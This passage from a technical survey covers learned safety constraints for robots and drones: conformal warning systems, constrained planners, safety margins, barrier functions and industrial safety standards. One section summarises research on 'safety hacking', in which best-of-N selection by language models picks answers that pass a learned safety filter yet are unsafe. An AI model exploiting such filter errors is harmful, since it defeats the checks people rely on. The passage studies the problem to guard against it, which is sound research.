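Here $d$ is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. The preprint prints the inequality reversed, as an upper bound on coverage. Its own proof and the theorem of Barber and colleagues both establish a lower bound, so this appears to be a misprint.

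With 25 stored states, a miss rate of 5% and $d=0.1$, the formula allows the miss rate to rise to 23%. A simpler argument limits the average miss rate to 15% in this case. The suspect region is fixed once the system has stored its data, so moving 10% of the failures elsewhere can add at most 10 percentage points to the average miss rate. The result of Barber and colleagues is looser here because it also covers data in which every stored example comes from a different distribution.

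Only changes in the unsafe states affect the guarantee. For example, it stays the same if the drone starts farther from the obstacles but crashes into them in the same way.

Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing how often the drone started on each side of the room, and so which obstacles it tended to hit. When the stored collisions included both sides, the miss rate stayed near 5% even when all the test flights started on one side. This is far below 77%, the formula's worst case for a change from an even split to one side only. But when the stored collisions came only from one side, the system missed many of the crashes on the other, and the miss rate rose steadily as more flights started there.

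A warning system can therefore cope with a change in how often each kind of failure occurs, as long as its data include examples of every kind.

### Turning the suspect region into a constraint

The warning system can stop the drone before a crash, but the drone still has to reach its goal. The obvious next step is to give the planner the suspect region as a learned constraint, so that the planned path avoids it. Feldman and colleagues tried this with 25 recorded collisions and a miss rate of 10%, and compared it with three other ways of using the data. They flew each version 50 times in the room with the four obstacles.

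| Controller | How it uses the recorded flights | Flights that collided |
|---|---|---|
| Original | It doesn't | 52% |
| Critic | Predicts the risk of each action, and switches to the least risky one if the risk exceeds 10% | 50% |
| Constraint | Plans around the suspect region, with a heavy penalty for entering it | 32% |
| Soft constraint | The same, with a tenth of the penalty | 30% |
| Backup | Flies as before until its plan enters the suspect region, then steers towards a recorded safe flight | 14% |

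The constraint prevented some crashes, but 32% of flights still crashed. If the warning system's miss rate had carried over to the constrained planner, only about 5% would have crashed (10% of 52%).

The 10% miss rate applies to the original controller's failures. Suppose a robot's shortest route goes through a narrow gap between two tables, and a person has stopped it there 25 times. The suspect region covers the gap and would catch nearly all of the robot's failures. If the planner then has to avoid the region, it takes the next shortest route, which may go through another narrow gap where the person has never stopped the robot because it has never been there. In that case, the unchanged suspect region misses every failure.

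Any planner that obeys the constraint never enters the suspect region, so all of its remaining failures happen outside it and its miss rate is 100%. The test penalized entering the region heavily instead of banning it, so that the planner would always have a solution, and a few crashes might therefore have happened inside. But Feldman and colleagues report that the crashes clustered around the corners of the obstacles, as one would expect if the planner were flying just past the places where earlier flights had crashed.

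With 50 flights per controller, the difference between 32% and 30% is a single crash, so softening the constraint made no clear difference. The comparison with the backup controller, 16 crashes to 7, is also rough. A larger test, with 500 flights for each of ten miss rates, gave similar results. Requesting a lower miss rate steadily reduced crashes with the backup controller but had little or no effect with the other three.

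The controller using the critic barely improved on the original controller, even though it kept the predicted risk low. Feldman and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the critic's training data, for which the critic's predictions were wrong. The comparison puts this method at a disadvantage, because the critic was trained on only 25 failures and then left unchanged, whereas its inventors used several hundred and kept training it as the robot gained experience. But it seems to have failed for the same reason as the constraint. Both controllers searched for actions that a learned model rated as safe, and some of those actions were unsafe.

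### Why searching harder can make a robot less safe

Optimising an imperfect score can produce results that score well but are bad in reality. A learned constraint adds another kind of error, because it also determines which options the optimiser may consider. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use the term *safety hacking* for selecting an option that passes the learned safety test but is unsafe. This can result from ordinary optimisation, without anyone intending it.

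Their main subject is language models that write several answers, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the one with the highest score. The mathematics also applies to a planner that draws $N$ random plans, discards those that violate a learned constraint, and carries out the cheapest of the rest. Suppose 1% of the plans it draws are unsafe but pass the test, and that these are cheaper than every safe plan. The planner then picks an unsafe plan whenever it draws at least one of them, which has probability

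$$1-(1-0.01)^N$$

The probability is 1% with one plan, 63% with 100 plans, and 99% with 500. The constraint is equally accurate in all three cases, but a faster computer makes the robot more dangerous because it can evaluate more plans.

Safe plans can also be cheap, and then the outcome depends on which kind is more common among the very cheapest. For any cost level, let $\Psi_A$ be the probability that a random plan is safe, passes the test and costs less than that level, and let $\Psi_B$ be the same for plans that are unsafe but pass. Wachi and colleagues show that

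$$\Pr[\text{unsafe plan chosen}]\ \ge\ (1-\Psi_A)^N-(1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the planner draws no safe plan below the cost level and at least one unsafe plan below it. With $\Psi_A=0.1\%$, $\Psi_B=1\%$ and 100 draws, it is 57%. If unsafe plans increasingly dominate at lower costs, the probability approaches one as the search grows. More search makes the robot safer if safe plans dominate instead.

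There is reason to expect a robot's planner to choose unsafe plans that a learned constraint wrongly permits. Engineers add a safety constraint because the planner would otherwise choose unsafe plans, so unsafe plans tend to score well on the planner's objective. For example, passing close to an obstacle or braking late saves time. If the learned constraint wrongly permits some of these plans, they are likely to be among the best-scoring plans left.

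A constraint that is accurate on average can still lead to unsafe choices. Wachi and colleagues construct examples in which the safety model and the score both have arbitrarily small average errors, yet the procedure almost always picks an unsafe option if it searches long enough. This takes about $1/\varepsilon$ draws, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of options that are unsafe but pass the safety filter. In their experiments with language models, too, an unsafe answer that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one as the number of answers grew.

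The theorems require independent draws from a fixed distribution. Many model predictive controllers, including the drone's planner, improve a single plan step by step, so the formulas don't apply to them. Such a planner probably has the same problem, though, because it can still move towards any plan that scores well on its objective and that the constraint permits.

An optimiser can exploit only the unsafe plans that a constraint wrongly permits. If the learned set lies entirely inside the true safe set, there are no such plans, however thoroughly the planner searches. Lindner and colleagues prove this containment for mixtures of safe demonstrations, but their guarantee depends on having the right features.

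### Adding a margin

The simplest response is to enlarge the suspect region, which works if the dangerous states that the constraint permits lie just outside it. This doesn't help with another gap on the far side of the room unless the region grows so large that the robot can hardly move. That may be why requiring a lower miss rate helped the constrained planner so little, since doing so only enlarges the region around the same 25 collisions.

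Engineers can give a guarantee for a margin if they know how much changing the controller can change the outcome. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a circle around each predicted position. Conformal prediction sets the circle's radius from past recordings. But pedestrians react to cars, so if the car uses a smaller circle and drives faster, the pedestrian may behave differently, and the recordings would then no longer apply.

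Their car starts with a radius large enough to be safe, such as 2 m, and updates it in rounds. In each round, it drives with a fixed plan, records what pedestrians do and computes a new radius $q$ from the recordings. Before changing its plan from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, it adds a margin:

$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta_T\,\|\pi'-\pi\|$$

Here $\|\pi'-\pi\|$ is the largest change in the car's action at any step, and the constant $\beta_T$ bounds how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of that change. Suppose the recordings give a radius of 1.2 m, the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², and each 1 m/s² can shift the pedestrian by at most 0.5 m. Then the new radius is 1.4 m. A large change in driving requires either a large margin or several rounds of smaller changes.

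Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that every round is safe with the chosen probability, and they give conditions under which the radius and the plan converge. They demonstrate this in simulations with a pedestrian and a quadcopter. Their guarantee applies to the data set actually collected, which makes it more demanding. Certifying a failure rate of 20% with 95% confidence takes at least 38 runs in every round by their formula. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar margin to other kinds of controllers, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to groups of robots.

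Finding $\beta_T$ is difficult because it requires knowing how strongly pedestrians react to the car. The method also assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in a pedestrian's path. But a very small difference in the car's speed may determine whether a pedestrian steps out or stays on the kerb, so no useful constant bounds the change in their path.

The margin also wouldn't repair the constraint in the drone test. A car that stays outside the circle can't hit a pedestrian who stays inside it, but a drone that stays outside the suspect region can still fail in a state the region doesn't cover. Enlarging the region makes the drone safe only if the region ends up covering every unsafe state the drone can reach, and a sample of the old controller's failures can't establish that.

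### Falling back on known safe flights

Feldman and colleagues' backup controller avoids this problem by leaving the original planner alone for as long as possible. At every step, the planner computes its plan as before, and the system checks whether any planned state is in the suspect region. Until one is, the drone flies exactly as it did when the researchers collected the data, so the calibration remains valid.

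When a planned state sets off the alarm, the drone switches to a backup mode. It finds the nearest recorded flight that was safe and never entered the suspect region, and steers towards that flight while treating the region as an obstacle. It returns to the original planner once it is close to the recorded flight and the predicted moment of danger has passed, or after a time limit.

The backup mode uses the suspect region as a constraint too, but this time the planner isn't free to look for the cheapest permitted route to the goal. It has to follow a path that the drone has already flown safely. Wachi and colleagues find a similar benefit in keeping a selection procedure close to its usual behaviour. If a share $\kappa$ of the options that pass the safety test are unsafe, the probability of choosing an unsafe one is at most

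$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

where $C$ measures how strongly the procedure concentrates on particular options. If it picks at random among those that pass, $C$ is 1. With $\kappa=1\%$ and $C=2$, the limit is about 11%, however many options the procedure examines. This limits how much optimisation can amplify the errors of the safety test, but it can't remove the errors.

The backup controller has a rule of thumb for safety but no proof. If the backup mode nearly always works, the remaining crashes are those without an alarm, which make up at most $\epsilon\beta$ of flights. In the test with 50 flights, this limit would have been 5.2%, but 14% crashed. In the larger test, the crash rate was close to the rule's estimate. The rule depends on having a recorded safe flight near enough to reach in time, which the miss rate does not measure.

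Feldman and colleagues also tried the backup controller on a real quadcopter, in a room with a table, a ladder and a gate. This time the original planner already had some obstacle avoidance, because without it the drone would nearly always have crashed, leaving no safe flights to fall back on. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights in a realistic model of the room and stopped 52, for example because the drone flew too low over the table or between the legs of the ladder. The team chose $\epsilon=9.6\%$ so that the rule of thumb would give a 5% failure rate.

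The drone then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. It flew higher over the table, went around the ladder instead of through it, and no longer got stuck near the gate. It mostly stayed outside the suspect region, and the researchers attributed the occasional violations to differences between the simulation and the real drone. On one flight it headed for the middle of the ladder before turning aside.

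These flights are good evidence that a person's judgements of simulated flights can change how a real drone behaves, but much weaker evidence about the drone's failure rate. Even 30 flights without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. The researchers compared the real flights with simulations of the original controller, so they did not measure whether flights in the real room improved.

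### Learning again from the new failures

A person could also watch the constrained robot, stop it when it fails in new ways, and add those states to the suspect region. This addresses the cause of the problem, because the new data come from the controller in use. But each update changes the controller again, so the guarantee applies only to the previous version unless the updates eventually stop changing the controller.

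The data also become harder to collect as the robot improves. If it fails in 32% of its runs, a person has to watch about 80 runs to see 25 failures. At 3%, it takes more than 800. The old failures have to stay in the data used to learn the constraint, since otherwise fixing a new gap in the constraint could reopen an old one for the planner to exploit. But they no longer show how the robot is likely to fail, so they shouldn't count fully when setting the threshold.

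Barber and colleagues give older examples less weight, for example by counting each one 10% less than the next newer one. On records of electricity use in Australia, a weighted version stayed close to its 90% target, while ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it for long periods. However, weighting limits what the method can guarantee, because old examples contribute almost nothing. With a 10% reduction per example, all the past data together carry no more weight than nine new examples, so the method can never certify a miss rate below 10%, however many failures the system has stored.

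Other methods keep adjusting the threshold during operation, making it more cautious after an error and less cautious after a period without any. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combines this approach with a learned safety filter. King's College London describes a related method for optimising a system whose safety constraint is unknown, which keeps the share of unsafe attempts below a chosen level without assuming anything about the shape of the constraint. Such guarantees typically apply to averages over time. They suit problems in which an unsafe attempt does little harm, because the system has to make some errors to correct itself.

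The cutting method of Xie and colleagues already learns this way. The person corrects plans made under the robot's current constraint, so they can object when the planner finds a plan that scores well on its objective but that the constraint wrongly permits. By contrast, Feldman and colleagues collected all their data before the planner had any constraint to exploit. With the cutting method, however, the person can object only to plans for tasks that come up during training, which is why the students' drone learned only the top edge of its gate.

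## Keeping the robot inside a learned constraint at every step

Even if a robot has learned exactly the constraint the person meant, it can still violate it, as the car did when each of its plans satisfied the constraint until it could no longer stop. To stay inside the constraint for as long as it runs, the robot needs plans that end in a state where it can safely remain, a model with a known limit on its errors, and a solver that finds each plan in time. The constraint also has to stay the same from one step to the next, but a robot that learns while it works keeps changing it.

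### Why the end of the plan matters

Engineers usually secure recursive feasibility with a *terminal set*. Every plan must end in this set, which has to be control-invariant and contain only states that satisfy the constraint. Suppose the controller has found an allowed plan with actions $u_0,\ldots,u_{T-1}$ that ends in the state $x_T$. The robot carries out $u_0$ and needs a new plan of $T$ actions. It already has $T-1$ of them, and they still lead to $x_T$. Because $x_T$ is in a control-invariant set, some allowed action $u$ keeps the robot in the set for one more step. The sequence

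$$u_1,\ u_2,\ \ldots,\ u_{T-1},\ u$$

is therefore an allowed plan. The solver may find a cheaper one, but at least one always exists, and the same argument works at every later step. For the car with the terminal set $d\ge v^2/10$, the extra action $u$ is full braking.

The argument fails if the first action takes the robot somewhere the model didn't predict, if the set is not control-invariant, or if the constraint changes between the two plans.

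For any robot that can stand still, an easy terminal set is the parked states that satisfy the constraint. An engineer can use this set without knowing the backward reachable tube, so it would work with many learned constraints. But a car that plans one second ahead and brakes at 5 m/s² could then never drive faster than 5 m/s, because every plan has to bring it to rest. Lunardi and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated robot arm. The controller never failed in 400 runs, but its cost was always more than 30% above the optimum, compared with 15% to 18% for controllers that used a larger, learned set.

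### What the logarithmic penalty covers

The directional-feedback method of Xie and colleagues has no terminal set. Its safety result comes from *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, 2021), a framework that turns constraints into penalties and aims at "guaranteeing safety throughout the entire learning and control process." In the directional-feedback method, the result covers only one planned trajectory under the model. It doesn't show that the next planning problem will have a solution or that the robot will follow the plan.

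This gap did little harm in the pendulum test. The constraint there applies only to the next state, which Xie and colleagues consider enough to keep the pendulum inside it permanently. They are right if the motor is strong enough, and their planning problem doesn't limit its torque, so some torque can always slow the pendulum enough by the next step. With a weak motor, the pendulum could be like the car at 8 m, still inside its constraint but certain to leave it.

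The drone's constraint is harder to guarantee. It limits a weighted sum of features over the plan. The first five states, including the current one, have no weight, and each state after the sixth has 10% less weight than the one before it. A hazard late in the plan therefore gains weight as the drone approaches it. For example, if the weighted sum is 0.95 against a limit of 1, and all of it comes from states late in the plan, the same states add up to about 1.06 one step later, and the plan is no longer allowed. Adding a terminal set would not be enough, because the argument for recursive feasibility requires the rest of an allowed plan to remain allowed. Limiting each state separately would avoid this problem.

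### When a correction arrives during braking

Suppose the car's plans must end at least $\theta_1+v_T^2/10$ metres from the wall, with $\theta_1=1$, so that it always stops with a metre to spare. The car is 11 m away at 10 m/s, braking at full force, and will stop exactly 1 m from the wall. An update based on the passenger's last correction then raises $\theta_1$ to 3. The car would need 13 m to satisfy the new constraint, so no allowed plan exists, and the logarithmic penalty is undefined for every plan the car could make.

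The car's planner has no solution to return, even though the car is not about to hit the wall. Xie and colleagues' published algorithm has steps for corrections, emergency stops and a satisfied user, but none for this case.

A correction that only loosens the constraint can't cause this, because the rest of the old plan still satisfies it. An engineer can also make sure that the car can keep satisfying any constraint it might learn until the next update. If the box of possible parameters includes only $\theta_1\ge 0$ and $\theta_2\ge 0.1$, every parameter in it gives a control-invariant set for brakes of 5 m/s². To choose this box, the engineer has to know how hard the car can brake, but not what the passenger wants. The problem can then occur only at the moment of an update.

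Xie and colleagues' experiments avoided some of the difficulty. In the games, the simulation paused for each update, which took about 0.15 s. On the real arm, a separate process calculated the update while the controller kept running, and touching the arm switched off its motor torques so that the person could move it. A car travelling at 10 m/s would move 1.5 m during a 0.15 s update, and its passenger couldn't hold it in place.

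The simplest remedy is to *soften* the constraint, letting the planner violate it for a penalty. In the example, the smallest possible violation is 2 m, and the planner can still return full braking. The penalty has to be large enough, though. If the car plans one second ahead at a constant braking rate $u$, with a penalty of $0.1u^2$ on braking, a penalty of 0.25 per metre of violation makes it brake at only 2.5 m/s². Any violation penalty above about 0.67 per metre gives full braking. A large enough penalty also makes the planner obey the constraint whenever it can. But Lunardi and colleagues point out that softening a terminal constraint does not guarantee safety, because the robot may leave the safe set and later break a constraint that matters.

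The controller could also delay the update. At each step, it would look for a plan that satisfies the new constraint, and keep the old constraint until it finds one. This preserves recursive feasibility, but the car would still stop 1 m from the wall, and the passenger would see no response to the correction. If the car had been 12 m from the wall, the controller could have made part of the change immediately by raising $\theta_1$ to 2.

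Delays also interfere with learning. After a cut, the old parameter lies on the edge of the hypothesis space. If the car keeps using it and the passenger makes another correction, the next cut goes through the same point and may remove little or nothing. The limit on the number of corrections assumes that every cut goes through the centre, so it would not cover such corrections.

A third option is to keep the last allowed plan and follow it when the solver fails. In Lunardi and colleagues' version, while the robot follows the old plan, a second processor computes how to bring it to rest from the plan's final state. They prove that the robot never violates its constraints if it can stop safely from every state in the learned set, the processors are available, and the stopping plan is ready before the old plan runs out. The proof also assumes an accurate model and fixed constraints. If an update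 tightens the constraints, the stored plan may violate the new ones.

Stopping may itself be unsafe. A restaurant robot that brakes hard can spill the food it was supposed to protect, and a drone that switches off its rotors will fall.

For the car, it makes sense to combine these methods. The braking distance to the wall should remain a hard constraint, and only the passenger's extra margin should be soft. If the solver fails, the car can use a stored braking plan. With this combination, the car may briefly break the passenger's new limit, but an update can't make it hit the wall.

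### Leaving room for errors

*Robust* model predictive control plans for every disturbance up to a known size. Suppose each step can add up to 2 cm of error to a delivery robot's predicted distance from a wall. Without corrections, the error could reach 20 cm after ten steps, so the plan would have to stay 20 cm farther from the wall than the constraint requires. But the robot will measure its position as it moves. If it removes half of any deviation at each step, the total after ten steps is at most $2+1+0.5+\cdots$, which is less than 4 cm, so a 4 cm margin is enough.

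The states the robot might reach around its planned path form a *tube*, which gives *tube MPC* its name. (This is different from a backward reachable tube.) The planner keeps the whole tube inside the constraint by tightening the constraint along the planned path. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use a version that chooses the feedback together with the plan. Leaving out the terms for the robot's actions, their tightened constraint is

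$$g(\zeta_k)+\tau_k\le 0,\qquad \tau_k=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big\|\nabla g(\zeta_k)\,\Phi_{k,j}\big\|$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the planned state $k$ steps ahead. $\Phi_{k,j}$ describes how much of the error from step $j$ remains at step $k$, and the gradient $\nabla g$ describes how strongly that remainder affects the constraint. For the delivery robot, the terms of the sum are the 2 cm, 1 cm, 0.5 cm and so on.

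The terminal set must also allow for disturbances. If a car's brakes may deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², we can use the set $d\ge v^2/8$ instead of $d\ge v^2/10$, which is no longer sufficient. Full braking then keeps the car in the set even when the brakes deliver only 4 m/s².

With a learned constraint, the margin depends on the learned parameters. Suppose the car's speed at the end of a plan could be 0.5 m/s higher than the planned 10 m/s. This requires about 1 m of extra margin if $\theta_2=0.1$ and about 2 m if $\theta_2=0.2$. A correction that changes $\theta_2$ therefore also changes the margin, which the controller has to recompute before using the new parameter. Xie and colleagues' penalty also keeps plans away from the limit, but by an amount that depends on $\gamma$ and the task's cost function, not on how wrong the model could be.

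### Checking one action at a time

A *safety filter* sits between a planner and the robot and changes an action only when necessary. A *predictive* safety filter first predicts what the action would lead to. In *model predictive shielding*, which Lunardi and colleagues describe, the filter simulates the robot taking the proposed action and then switching to a backup controller. If the backup would bring the robot to a known safe set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup immediately.

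For the car, the backup is full braking, and the safe set contains the states in which the car is stopped before the wall. If the planner proposes coasting for 0.1 s from 11 m at 10 m/s, the filter allows it because the car could still stop from 10 m. At 10 m, the filter rejects coasting and brakes fully, which is safe but unpleasant. Lunardi and colleagues warn that a planner unaware of the safety constraint may trigger the backup often and perform badly. The simulation may also have to run too far ahead to finish in time.

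This kind of filter suits learned constraints because nobody has to prove in advance that the backup works everywhere. The filter can check the simulated states against the latest learned constraint. If an update makes the current state unacceptable, the filter continues with the backup, so the car in the earlier example would keep braking.

A *control barrier function* makes a similar check without simulating the future. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive in the set the robot should stay in. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, call it valid if, in every state of a region that contains this set, some allowed action $u$ satisfies

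$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The margin $h$ may shrink while it is large, but it must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. A robot that starts inside the set and always satisfies this condition stays inside, provided the model is exact and the control changes smoothly enough.

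For the car, $h=d-v^2/10$ works. With braking $u$, $h$ changes at a rate of $v(u/5-1)$. If $\alpha(h)=h$ and the car is travelling at 10 m/s, it need not brake at $d=20$ m, but the condition requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 15 m, at least 4 m/s² at 12 m and full braking at 10 m. The car slows down earlier than with the predictive filter. The plain distance $h=d$ isn't valid because braking doesn't change the speed instantly. For example, at 8 m and 10 m/s, no action satisfies the condition.

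The filter chooses the allowed action closest to the one the planner proposed. This is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly, but only if someone has found a valid $h$.

### Learning a barrier function from demonstrations

Robey and colleagues learn $h$ from safe demonstrations and give conditions under which it is valid. Their method requires exact dynamics and a specified safe set, such as the positions in which two aircraft are far enough apart. It uses the demonstrations to find a smaller set inside the specified one where the robot can always remain, rather than to learn what counts as unsafe.

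The method draws a small ball around every demonstrated state and takes the region that these balls cover. It then samples states from a thin layer around this region. The learned function must be at least $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at the demonstrated states and at most $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at the sampled ones. To rule out positive values between the samples, the proof uses a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, an upper limit on how steeply $h$ can change. If no point in the layer is more than $\bar\epsilon$ from a sample, then throughout the layer

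$$h(x)\ \le\ L\bar\epsilon-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$$

This is negative if $\bar\epsilon<\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L$. For example, with $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}=0.5$ and a slope of at most 2 per metre, every point in the layer must be within 25 cm of a sample. Extending the barrier condition from the demonstrated states to the states between them requires similar bounds on density and smoothness.

These requirements can conflict because the function has to fall from $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ to $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ over a short distance without being too steep. Robey and colleagues warn that setting these values too high can make the learning problem unsolvable or the certified set very small.

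Dense data are also hard to collect for complex robots. Sampling ten values per dimension means covering 100 combinations for the car's two dimensions and a trillion for an arm with twelve. Robey and colleagues explicitly verified all their conditions for a two-dimensional problem. They also learned constraints that keep two simulated aircraft apart, in one case using data from people playing a video game.

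*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) replaces exact dynamics and direct measurements of the state with a model of each, and a limit on each model's error everywhere. The barrier condition then has to hold for every system and every state within those limits. For instance, if the car's brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² and its distance estimate may be up to 0.5 m too high, the estimate must be at least 13 m when the car is moving at 10 m/s.

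The validity conditions again require dense data and limits on how steeply the functions change. Lindemann and colleagues tested the approach in a driving simulator with a colour camera. They assume that the measurements determine the state uniquely, so a sequence of images must be enough to recover the car's position and speed. Thick fog or a dirty lens could violate this assumption.

Neural networks can represent more complicated barrier functions, but usually without proofs. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* learns which states the demonstrators avoided, labels states accordingly, and then trains a network on those labels. The table shows how often the resulting filters allowed a collision or another failure in simulation. It also includes a network trained with correct labels and one trained with the method of Lindemann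 and colleagues.

| Task | Labels learned from demonstrations | Correct labels | Method of Lindemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot avoiding an obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Car at a fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 75.0% |

The learned labels did nearly as well as the correct ones in the first three tasks but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of that difference came from a shortcut in training, and without it the quadrotor's collision rate was 9.3%. The last column shows how badly the method can perform when nobody has verified the conditions of Lindemann and colleagues' theorem. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the comparison reports no check of those conditions. Even the method's perfect score in the first task is misleading, since the robot reached its goal in only 9.8%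 of runs.

### Learned safe sets in the planner

Lunardi and colleagues put a learned set into a model predictive controller for a robot arm. Their network takes the arm's joint positions and direction of motion and estimates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop safely. The controller subtracts a safety margin from this estimate. For four moving joints, computing the 600,000 training examples took about 10 hours on a 32-core machine. For five joints, 1.2 million examples took about 72 hours. If a person's correction changed the constraint, the learned set would no longer match it, and recomputing the set this way would take far too long during operation.

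The learned sets were not quite control-invariant. The researchers tested 100,000 states near the edge of each set and found no way to keep the arm inside from 0.91% of them with four joints and 0.72% with five. They therefore designed controllers that let the arm leave the set as long as it can return in time. The weakest condition that still gives recursive feasibility failed in only 0.02% of the tested states with four joints and 0.071% with five. But the theorems require that it never fail, and a planner that minimizes its objective may spend a lot of time near the edge of the set.

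One of these controllers, called *receding-constraint MPC*, uses a hard constraint to keep at least one planned state in the set. If the 45th state of a plan is in the set, the next plan must have its 44th state in the set, the one after that its 43rd, and so on. A soft constraint also penalizes new plans that end outside the set. When a plan ends inside it, the hard constraint moves back to the end of the plan.

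This controller is recursively feasible if, from every state in the set, the arm can return to the set in exactly $K$ steps, where $K$ is the same for all states and no longer than the horizon. An earlier version of the proof let the number of steps differ between states. Lunardi and colleagues correct this, because the controller may rely on a different planned state in each new plan, and the arm might then never return in time.

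A controller with no terminal constraint failed in almost 70% of 400 simulated runs when it planned 15 steps ahead. Receding-constraint MPC, planning 45 steps ahead, failed in fewer than 2% when the safety margin was above 30%. Failures became more common when the researchers changed the masses and other inertial properties of the simulated arm but not the controller's model of it. None of the controllers accounts for such errors directly, so the researchers added small margins by hand.

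Solving each planning problem completely would have taken too long, so the solver made only one improvement to the previous plan at each step. Receding-constraint MPC then finished 99% of its calculations within 4.78 ms, under the 5 ms available. Because an unfinished solution can violate the constraints, the controller checked the joint limits and obstacles, and went back to the previous plan if the new one failed. It did not check the learned set, because doing so caused many unnecessary stops. In one simulation that Lunardi and colleagues examine, the state that should have been in the set was sometimes slightly outside it.

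The controller also ran on a real six-joint arm, which followed a box in a person's hand without violating a constraint, even when the person led the arm towards obstacles. The solver was fast enough 99% of the time, but the whole control cycle met its 10 ms deadline only 92% of the time. Because of friction in the joints, the planner used its own predictions instead of measurements, and the arm's built-in controller followed the planned motion. The experiment shows that the method can run at nearly the required speed, but not how well the planner performs when the arm departs from the plan.

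### Planning from camera images

When a robot has only camera images, the engineer may have neither a list of state variables nor equations of motion. Nath and colleagues train one network to compress images into a short list of numbers and another to predict how those numbers will change. A third network classifies the compressed images as safe or unsafe. Conformal prediction then bounds the prediction errors, and the planner uses that bound to build a tube.

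Nath and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the tube for a whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. They divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally between the steps, so a 5% failure probability over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step. At that level, the method needs at least 399 recorded transitions to calculate a finite error limit. The proof assumes that errors during operation follow the same pattern as the recorded ones, and that the feedback controller keeps the robot inside the tube as long as the errors stay within the limit. A planner that searches for new routes can easily violate the first assumption. Nath and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the tube in the region that their data cover.

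The robot can stay in the tube and still be unsafe, because the classifier may be wrong about what is in the tube. A separate calibration step limits the share of unsafe images the classifier accepts to a chosen level, but the theorem about the tube doesn't account for these mistakes. The guarantee also covers only one plan at a time. The planning problem has no control-invariant terminal set, so having a safe plan now doesn't guarantee that the robot will have one later.

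The tests used 35 simulated runs per task. The table compares the full method with a planner that used the same learned constraint but no tube.

| Task | Safe runs with the tube | Safe runs without it | Planning time per step with the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an arm's joint within a range of angles | 100% | 100% | 0.36 s |
| Carrying a cube with the gripper below 9 cm | 94.3% | 30.6% | 0.36 s |
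| Moving a rope around an obstacle with two arms | 100% | 69.4% | 0.65 s |

The tube made a large difference in two of the three tasks and barely increased the planning time. Still, 35 safe runs out of 35 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%. The safety labels came from the simulator's rules, so the classifier didn't have to learn from inconsistent human judgements.

Nath and colleagues also had two real robot arms stretch a rope, but they used the planner without the safety constraint or the tube. The full method takes 0.36 s to plan one step and would need to be much faster for many real machines. A car at 10 m/s travels 3.6 m in that time.

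## Learned and specified limits in safety engineering and law

Researchers who learn constraints from people start with corrections or demonstrations and try to prove something about the result, while safety engineers start with the ways a machine could hurt someone. The engineers write down a limit for each one and then have to show that the machine will respect it reliably enough. A company that wants to sell a robot with a learned constraint will eventually have to deal with these engineers and, in Europe, with the law as well.

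### From a hazard to a limit

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to pass parts to a worker. An engineer lists the hazards, such as the arm hitting the worker's head or trapping a hand, and estimates how bad and how likely each injury is. If a better design can't remove a hazard, the engineer adds a *safety function*, such as "stop the arm before it can touch a person". The engineer then decides how often this function may fail, builds it, and checks that the finished machine performs it, a step called validation.

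The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to carry out this kind of risk assessment. It also requires them to address risks through safer design first, then protective devices, and finally warnings to the user.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the installation around it. Both have new 2025 editions. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. IBF Solutions, which sells safety compliance software, reports that Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function and assigns a reliability level to each. The old edition mostly required the same level for all safety functions.

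### How far a robot must stay from a person

One of these safety functions is *speed and separation monitoring*, which keeps the robot far enough from people that it can stop before touching them. The formula for the distance used to be in a separate technical specification. The 2025 edition moved it into a normative annex, meaning a binding part of the standard, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains. It adds up everything that can reduce the gap before the robot has stopped:

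$$S_p=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, $T_r$ is the time the robot takes to react, and $T_s$ is the time it then takes to stop. $S_s$ is the robot's braking distance. $C$ allows for a hand that gets past the sensor undetected at first, and the two $Z$ terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

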